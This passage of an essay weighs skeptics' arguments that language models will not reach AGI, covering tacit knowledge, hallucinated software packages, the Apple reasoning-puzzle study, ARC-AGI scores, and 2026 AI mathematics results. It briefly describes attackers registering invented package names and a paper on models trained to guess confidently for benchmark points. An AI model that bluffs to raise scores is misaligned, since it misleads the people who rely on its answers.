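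Doctorow could reply that a chess program has only one skill, and that every generally intelligent creature so far has been conscious. Perhaps consciousness lets people cope with new situations. This is possible, because nobody has a settled theory of what consciousness does. But if some task does require consciousness, a machine without it would fail at the task, and a machine that succeeded would have to be conscious. Either way, people would have to test the machine on the task to find out what it can do, even if they were sure beforehand that it was not conscious.

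Something also doesn't need to be conscious to do harm. A virus has no experiences, but it spreads, evolves resistance to drugs and kills people. A corporation probably has no experiences of its own, but it can pursue a goal for a century while every person in it is replaced.

In a 2017 *Wired* article, *Gimme Shelter*, Doctorow described corporations as "immortal life-forms" that automate away so much labor that most people become surplus. In April 2026, he wrote that these "artificial lifeforms" had escaped human control, corrupted the ways people find out what is true, and conquered legislatures, agencies and courts. Gizmodo's *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures are already among us, argues scientist* quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers similarly calling corporations artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents. Like Doctorow, he thinks the risk of a robot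 takeover is very small.

Someone who fears corporations for these reasons cannot dismiss the danger of AI just because it has no inner life. But Doctorow can fairly point out that a corporation gets its intelligence from the people who work for it, while an AI would have to supply its own. So the comparison doesn't show that software will ever be as capable as a corporation, and whether it will is a separate question from whether it is conscious.

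### Bodies and experience

The critics' argument about what people learn by doing is stronger. Riley borrows from the philosopher Michael Polanyi the idea of "tacit knowledge", which means things people know how to do but cannot easily explain, such as riding a bike or playing an instrument. He argues that writing is therefore a vast but limited record of human knowledge.

rollofthedice2 answers that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding a bike involves. That may be true, but somebody who has memorized the description will still fall off. Riding depends on quick corrections that riders make without being able to say what they are, so very little text records them. A robot could learn them by practicing, but it would then be learning from experience, as Riley says people do.

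Scientists also rely on tacit knowledge, so it matters even for the intellectual work that most definitions of AGI concern. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they ignored a fringe paper. They relied mostly on what they had absorbed from years of talking with other experts in a closed group. Experts seldom publish their reasons for ignoring a paper, so a system that learns only from the literature may fail to identify papers that aren't worth reading.

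This is a real limitation, though part of it is lack of access, which a laboratory could fix by letting an AI read its messages and listen to its meetings. The AI would then have to retain what it learned and refine its judgment over months, as a new researcher does. An LLM whose weights stay fixed after training can keep notes, but it is not clear that notes can replace the judgment people develop by making mistakes and having colleagues correct them.

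Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann, who study cognition, have a more radical objection. They hold that human language depends on having a body, taking part in a shared life, and being precarious, which roughly means having something to lose. They do not think computation can capture any of this. In *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the education writer Stephen Downes calls their article "really wrong, but wrong in some interesting ways". Birhane and McGann may well be right about some uses of language. A promise means less from a system that loses nothing by breaking it. But a translation or a tax return can be correct whether or not its author has anything at stake, so their argument is more about what an AI's words are worth than about how much intellectual work the AI can do.

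Lupyan et al. nearly reverse the argument from embodiment. They think language is a large part of what makes human intelligence general, because people who learn a word gain an abstraction that others have already worked out. Their clearest example is exact numbers. Hardly anyone could invent number words alone, and people who grow up without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities even when everyone around them can count. Lupyan et al. predict that AI trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies, other people's thoughts, and the many skills unrelated to survival.

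LeCun is betting on roughly the opposite approach, in which a system first learns how the physical world behaves. Brain scans cannot settle this disagreement. Lupyan et al. point out that the direct test is to train some networks on language and others only on nonlinguistic data, then compare their abilities. If the networks without language did as well on abstract reasoning, Riley would have good evidence that the industry was wrong to start with language. If they did badly, bodies and experience would look more like additions to language models than replacements for them.

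## What the errors of language models show

Many people who doubt that LLMs are leading to AGI have a simpler reason than anything in neuroscience: they have watched a chatbot make a ridiculous mistake. Skeptics have built an argument on such mistakes:

1. LLMs make errors that nobody who understood the subject would make.
2. These errors come from the method, so improved versions of it will keep making them.
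3. A system that makes errors like these is not generally intelligent.
4. So the method cannot lead to AGI.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the errors come from the method. Without that claim, it applies only to current models, and next year's may do better. A skeptic can support the claim by explaining how the method produces an error or by showing that the error persists through several generations of models.

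### Invented facts

LLMs sometimes generate false statements in fluent, confident prose, such as a plot summary of a book that nobody wrote. Researchers call this hallucination. Doctorow gave an example from programming in his Washington speech. Programmers build on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for common jobs. In his example, the library for reading web pages is lib.html.text.parsing and the one for Word documents is lib.docx.text.parsing, but the one for PDFs is lib.text.pdf.parsing. Code written by an LLM is likely to include lib.pdf.text.parsing, which fits the pattern but does not exist. Criminals can then publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it.

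LLMs invent software packages often enough for researchers to measure the rate. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models had to answer without looking anything up, and they invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. On the same requests, the commercial models of 2024 had invented 5.2% on average and the best of them 3.59%, while open-source models had averaged 21.7%. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%. So the leading open models have caught up, but the best rate has not improved in about two years.

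Smaller models still do much worse. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages 0–10% of the time on routine requests and 40–73% of the time on requests designed to induce this error. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieving relevant information for the model cut the average rate for Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. The method in *PackMonitor* (2026) is meant to bring the rate to zero by monitoring the model's output as it writes.

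All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which are one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models picked up informal names from the same tutorials, or stretched a naming convention too far. This is close to Doctorow's explanation, but it does not mean that the models only copy. A child who says "goed" has probably never heard an adult say it, but has learned a rule and applied it to an exception. A programmer who knew the names of the web and Word libraries might guess the same wrong name for the PDF one, though a careful programmer would know it was a guess and check.

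Doctorow calls such bugs "literally statistically indistinguishable" from working code, which makes them hard for a human reviewer to spot. A simple program can catch most of them by looking up each name in the public registry, but this fails once somebody registers an invented name. The attack Doctorow describes is real but still uncommon. Churilov found that about 1% of the names had been registered within six months, in at least one case with malware.

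*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains why a model guesses when it could admit ignorance. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores are training it to guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty.

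If they are right, part of the problem is an incentive that developers can change without abandoning LLMs. Another part does come from next-token prediction. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has hardly ever seen the date can only produce a plausible one. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model whose probabilities are accurate will state some false facts even under ideal conditions. Their result does not cover a model that has learned to decline to answer, but declining at the right moments is hard. GPT-5.4-mini, which Churilov ran at its lowest reasoning setting, gave no usable code for 31.5% of requests, far more than any other model tested. It still invented a larger share of the packages it mentioned than any other model did.

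Invented facts are probably the skeptics' best example of an error that comes from the method behind language models, as long as the model works from memory. They are a weaker objection to a coding agent that can search a package registry, since human programmers aren't expected to know package names from memory either.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Critics of AGI claims took up *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) within days of its publication in June 2025. In this study, six researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They used puzzles because a model may already have seen the answers to a standard mathematics test, and because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules. A program checked every move.

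The best known of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767.

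Ordinary LLMs matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both failed every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time and the eight-disc version almost never. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models always failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers" to reasoning that generalizes.

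In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and concluded that the chances of models like Claude reaching AGI "seem truly remote". Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered LLMs overhyped.

Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail with eight discs, which weakens the argument. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal, but it is a higher standard than doing the intellectual work people can do, and no human would meet it.

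#### Answers that were too long to write

The main objection to the study is that the models could not have written out the longest answers even if they knew every move. A move takes up about 10 tokens, so a full answer for 15 discs needs about 328,000, but the researchers allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models only 64,000.

Lawrence Chan of METR repeated part of the experiment in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025). He found that with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct general method, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. This is a more ordinary explanation for the shrinking chains of thought. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. In a small number of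 trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

Lawsen's paper, most of which Claude Opus wrote, went viral as a rebuttal. He later said that it was a joke and full of errors, The Decoder reported. But one of its points was correct and serious. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple paper gave the boat's capacity as three for these sizes, so it had apparently marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles.

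Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, removing towers of more than 12 discs and crossings with six or more pairs. They also replied convincingly that the answer for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and that the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. The models also failed at the river crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

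Errors accumulating at a constant rate do not explain the eight-disc failures either. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate a model would solve the five-disc tower only 46% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it. The models apparently became less reliable at each move as the tower grew, which is a real weakness despite the objection about length.

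#### Later reruns

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no answer was long, but it still began to fail at around eight discs. On river crossings that have a solution, it reliably moved as many as 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

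If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring it back, and repeating this works for any number of pairs. If it holds three, the solver has to search for one of very few safe sequences. So the model could carry out a long routine, and the shortage of safe moves made a crossing hard for it, rather than the number of pairs.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a fairly small LLM for one move at a time, discarded badly formed answers, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. If an LLM gives the right move 99% of the time, without voting it will almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. Requiring a four-vote lead cuts the chance of a wrong move to about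 one in 96 million, provided the errors are independent, and the whole run then succeeds about 99% of the time.

This result suggests that an unreliable component doesn't make a long task impossible. Engineers have long built dependable computers and networks from parts that sometimes fail. But people had divided this task into single moves beforehand, and few real jobs come so neatly divided.

The two sides still disagree about whether to test an LLM alone or with tools. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that writes a program to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a calculus exam meant to test understanding. Chan replies that he could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a program. Banning tools makes sense in a study of how a model reasons, but less sense in a test for AGI, because people do most of their intellectual work with paper,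 calculators and computers.

### Uneven ability

Mitchell makes a more general objection in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), whose title is a term researchers use for the uneven abilities of AI systems. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but an AI system may solve advanced mathematics and then fail at an elementary school problem. One of her examples, from an earlier Apple study, asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Every model in the study did worse when the researchers added irrelevant details like this. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, lost 17.5 percentage points.

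She argues that unevenness makes test scores misleading. Bar examiners can assume that a candidate who passes has other skills a lawyer needs, and has not memorized much of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. A system can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. In 2018 researchers reported that a network for detecting skin cancer was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often put rulers beside malignant lesions.

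These are good reasons not to infer AGI from a list of high scores, but weaker reasons to think that models will stay bad at the tasks they now fail. Mitchell writes only that the inconsistency "arguably" results from intrinsic limitations of LLMs. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. Yet Sutskever now runs a company that aims to build superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't think the problem rules it out.

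#### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Each puzzle in the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI, from 2019, shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Skeptics could reasonably cite the test as evidence that scaling alone did not produce flexible reasoning.

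In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, or 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, then released a harder set of puzzles, followed by a third version made of small interactive games with no instructions.

| Version | Released | Early score of leading models | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
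| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% (o3) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% | 97.72% (Claude Fable 5.2) and 100% (GPT-6.2), both listed by November 2026 |

Both sides can cite this table. When each new version came out, the leading models scored close to zero, including o3, which had just done well on very similar puzzles. That is what one would expect if companies were fixing one weakness at a time. But models took five years to do well on the first version, eleven months on the second and about eight months on the third.

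### Errors that went away and errors that stayed

Some failures that critics called fundamental have disappeared. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that if he put an object on a table and pushed the table, the object would obviously move too. He believed that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By the following year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering that the object would move. In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Later chatbots correctly describe the mixture as harmless.

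LeCun's example damages the skeptics' argument more, because he made a prediction about the method and the reason he gave for it was wrong. Text contains a lot of indirect evidence about tables and the things on them, even if nobody states the rule.

Other failures have lasted. The best models still invent software packages from memory at about the 2024 rate, although companies have had good reason to reduce it. In her 2026 essay, Mitchell still described models that answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with an equivalent one. Models also still fail at much of the paid work that people do remotely.

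Skeptics reply that fixing the famous examples does not show general competence. Once a failure has spread online, its correct answer is in the next model's training data, and developers can also train on similar problems. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus grants that neural networks handle unfamiliar problems somewhat better than they did in 1998, but he still considers handling them the core challenge. The skeptics' reply is fair, but as with the AI effect, they have to say beforehand what would count as success.

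Disguising a familiar problem can help show whether a model is generally competent or has only been patched to handle particular examples. A model that understood a puzzle would do equally well whatever names the puzzle used. Chan found that models did much better on a river crossing puzzle with three pairs when he used traditional names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than when he wrote about actors and agents. Sometimes a model's reasoning failed to reach a solution but its final answer was still correct, probably because it had memorized the answer.

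Researchers can also track an error rate over thousands of cases, as Churilov did, since a company can patch a few notorious examples but not every possible request. But in earlier versions of the study, Churilov counted some correct code as wrong because a package's name can differ from the name programmers use to load it. Correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's error rate by about a fifth.

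Chan has said he would be persuaded that LLMs have a fundamental limit if they remained easily distracted by irrelevant details, or if their reliability plateaued far below that of people. He would also want a reason to think that researchers could not fix the problem. METR's measurements up to early 2026 showed no such plateau in the length of tasks that models can finish, though there may be one in their recall of package names.

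The first scores on a new kind of test are especially informative because developers have had no chance to prepare for it. Chollet's standard for AGI is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for them and hard for machines. If the leading models did well on a fourth ARC-AGI the day it came out, patching would be a poor explanation for their scores. Another start near zero would give the skeptics a good reason to discount the 100% on the third version.

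## Whether AI can produce new knowledge

Near the end of his Verge essay, Riley argued that an AI system could stop making silly mistakes and still only rearrange what people already know. It might "remix and recycle our knowledge in interesting ways", he wrote, but it would be "forever trapped in the vocabulary we've encoded in our data", a "dead-metaphor machine". He was thinking of the scientific revolutions described by the historian Thomas Kuhn, in which scientists replace their basic concepts, as when Einstein's relativity displaced Newton's absolute space and time. Riley thinks people do this because they become dissatisfied with inherited ideas, whereas an LLM has no reason to be dissatisfied with its data.

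The argument is that a model fitted to existing text can only recombine it, and that discovery needs a break with existing ideas. On this view, such a model cannot discover anything, and LLMs will not lead to AGI if AGI includes the ability to do science.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "recombine" means. Suppose a field has 1,000 known techniques and a proof uses ten of them in order. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, nearly all of them useless, and finding one that works could take a career even though every technique was already known. If that counts as recombination, so does much of human mathematics. The premise also leaves out post-training, which can reward any answer that passes a check, including one that nobody has written down before.

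The second premise fits Einstein better than it fits most scientists. Kuhn himself thought that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they all accept.

New knowledge can mean new facts, new proofs or new concepts. New facts alone are not impressive, since a pocket calculator produces one whenever it multiplies two long random numbers. A proof establishes that a claim must be true, and it can be extremely hard to find even when everyone already believes the claim. A new concept, such as negative numbers or the gene, changes which questions people can ask. Riley's examples are about concepts, but his conclusion that a model can only remix what is known would also apply to proofs.

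### Discoveries that fell apart

AI companies have strengthened the skeptics' case by announcing discoveries that did not hold up. In November 2023 Google DeepMind said its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it called equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. GNoME is a neural network that estimates a possible crystal's energy. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. The system generated candidates partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and DeepMind checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations. DeepMind singled out about 380,000 as the most stable.

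The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of those 380,000 and reported in April 2024 that they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Doctorow cites this critique as an example of AI hype, and it is a fair response to the "800 years" claim. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because GNoME is not one. DeepMind's main problem was that it could generate candidates far faster than anyone could identify the useful ones. Its calculations estimated the compounds' stability but not their usefulness to chemists.

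The second episode involved an LLM. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that tracks the more than a thousand problems Erdős left behind, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom's site listed a problem as "open" only to mean that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post.

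This is what the recombination argument would predict. The search was useful, since mathematicians had lost track of those papers, but it produced no new mathematics. Checking the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, would not have caught the mistake, because the proofs were correct. Lean can establish that a proof is valid but not that it is new. Novelty is easier to establish for famous problems, because many specialists would have heard about an earlier solution.

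### The unit distance problem

Seven months later, an OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the grid is shrunk so that five steps make one unit, each of these points has 12 neighbors at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5², and there are about 6*n* pairs. Other spacings raise the multiple further as *n* grows, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

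On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved this. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the model found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. However small δ is, these arrangements have more pairs than the kind of grid Erdős considered once *n* is large enough.

The blogger vzocca writes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that the model "invented no new machinery" and that its one original contribution was to combine known parts in a way nobody had tried. People had supplied the problem and the techniques, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. This is recombination in the broad sense, yet it overturned a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years. Marcus called it "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's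 latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026).

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Blow-up is easier to see in a simpler equation, where a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square becomes infinite after one unit of time. On September 8 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that fluids can blow up under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

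It is unclear how much of this proof came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. Live Science reported that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the key idea may have come from people, so this proof is a poor test of the recombination argument.

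Even so, Buckmaster called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", Scientific American reported. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One...* that mathematicians were still struggling to follow the proof two weeks later. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result of their own, which needs no outside force. They also relied heavily on AI.

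### The October release

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Most of the rest were solutions to special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

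People contributed little to most of the individual solutions. OpenAI said that most came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Someone still had to choose each problem, and mathematicians had spent decades developing the problems and the methods for attacking them.

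Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's prediction that mathematicians would need months to learn whether the proofs contained important new ideas or were "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques". The first reactions suggest there were some proofs of each kind.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a trick of his own in an AI model's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had not thought of using it on these problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

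The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain something newer. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, unless every problem in a large class called NP has an efficient solution. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing a message with so much redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that the code was neither of two familiar ones. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her comments in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She also complained that nobody could read the paper without AI help.

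The most surprising result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function. The inputs at which this function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The October paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the possible region. One commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues rated its originality as "nothing much", and the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for isolating primes. The mathematician Frank Calegari nevertheless called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without proving the full hypothesis.

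### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic had already set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, while 60 other copies of it checked its approaches and Anthropic's staff did little more than tell it to "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about how many of the zeros lie where Riemann said they should. Nobody had steered it toward that result, which was much less important than a proof would have been. Anthropic says two of its own mathematicians then examined the work.

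On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found the proof together, and released 17.4 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed that the statement and the proof were correct, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

The proof guarantees a much more precise count of the primes. Under the October result, the number of primes up to *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis reduces this bound to about √*x*. There are roughly 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and the prediction could be off by about 100 trillion under the October result but by only about 100 million under the hypothesis.

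*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described who did what. The proof derives from a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier, related problem, which involves counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. His method constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (*x* − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero *m* times over, there are at most *D*/*m* solutions.

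Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so this part of the method does not work for the primes. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a promising parallel, which led to using a chain of operations called theta lifts in place of repeated zeros. Claude proposed making the chain about √*X* steps long to study the primes up to *X*. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that there were dozens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

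Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a reason to praise it, but he also has a reason to claim credit for himself. His account is the best available evidence of who did what. It suggests that he chose the direction and Claude did most of the later work, including some of the inventive steps.

### How much people had to contribute

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), published two days after the announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he stressed that it had required extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. He added that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician.

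Alpöge's letter supports the part about guidance. Choosing which two ideas to combine may be the hardest part of research, and a system that needs a person to do that is not doing a mathematician's whole job. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, makes the human contribution sound smaller by calling it "judicious and patient prompting", but good judgment about what to try next is a large part of what senior mathematicians offer their students.

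The October results are the better test of whether guidance is essential in general, and they show that it is not. One prompt cannot steer an agent around obstacles that appear an hour later, so the model had to choose its own approach to most of those problems. However, it failed to make publishable progress on about nine in ten problems. Perhaps guidance mattered most for the hardest ones. The partial Riemann result does not settle whether it did, because OpenAI says the result did not come from the standard procedure.

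Nobody has tested whether Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. The summer attempt is some evidence for Marcus's position, since encouragement alone was not enough, but it took place before the October release. Alpöge's timeline of advances begins with one of OpenAI's October 6 announcements, so some of the ideas he brought to Claude may have come from another AI.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

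Marcus first responded to the October release by complaining about its secrecy. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that outsiders knew nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate, and could not tell whether it had written each proof in one go or had worked back and forth with Lean. He concluded that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of Lean and machine-generated training data, with no generality at all.

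He was mostly right. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, and Leech and colleagues found that only those ten had prompts. He overstated his point about the failure rate, because OpenAI did publish statistics on how many problems it had attempted. But a 9% success rate means little unless we know how the 4,000 problems were chosen. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, said that serious scientific discussion of these tools should require information about how problems were selected and about the failures.

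As Marcus argued, the secrecy limits what anyone can infer about the model's abilities outside mathematics. But mathematicians can examine the proofs without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, so the secrecy does not weaken the evidence that it can find new ones.

### Success where answers can be checked

Marcus's most important objection is that mathematics is unusual. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable, and Marcus does not expect methods that depend on formal checking to help as much there. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he considered an amazing use of brute force "that didn't generalize to all that much else".

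The comparison with Deep Blue is too harsh. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the October results ranged over number theory, topology and the theory of algorithms, and people also use Claude to write programs and prose. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates prefers a comparison with Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from playing against itself, but it estimated that there was only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Like chess, Go has a clear winner, so this example does not answer Marcus's point about checking.

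In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whose title is a joke at the skeptics' expense, Aaronson noted that people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but had not needed to retract any that had one. The models evidently still make mistakes that a proof checker would catch.

The same month, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper on a proposed quantum theory of gravity developed using GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat reports that physicists are contesting it. A computer might be able to check the algebra in such a paper, but not whether the theory describes the universe. In the experimental sciences, checking an idea usually requires an experiment, which can take months. DeepMind had the same difficulty with its crystals.

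Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, saw almost the same limit on what the methods can do as Marcus did, but was far more alarmed. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky thinks this includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that might be extended to make one.

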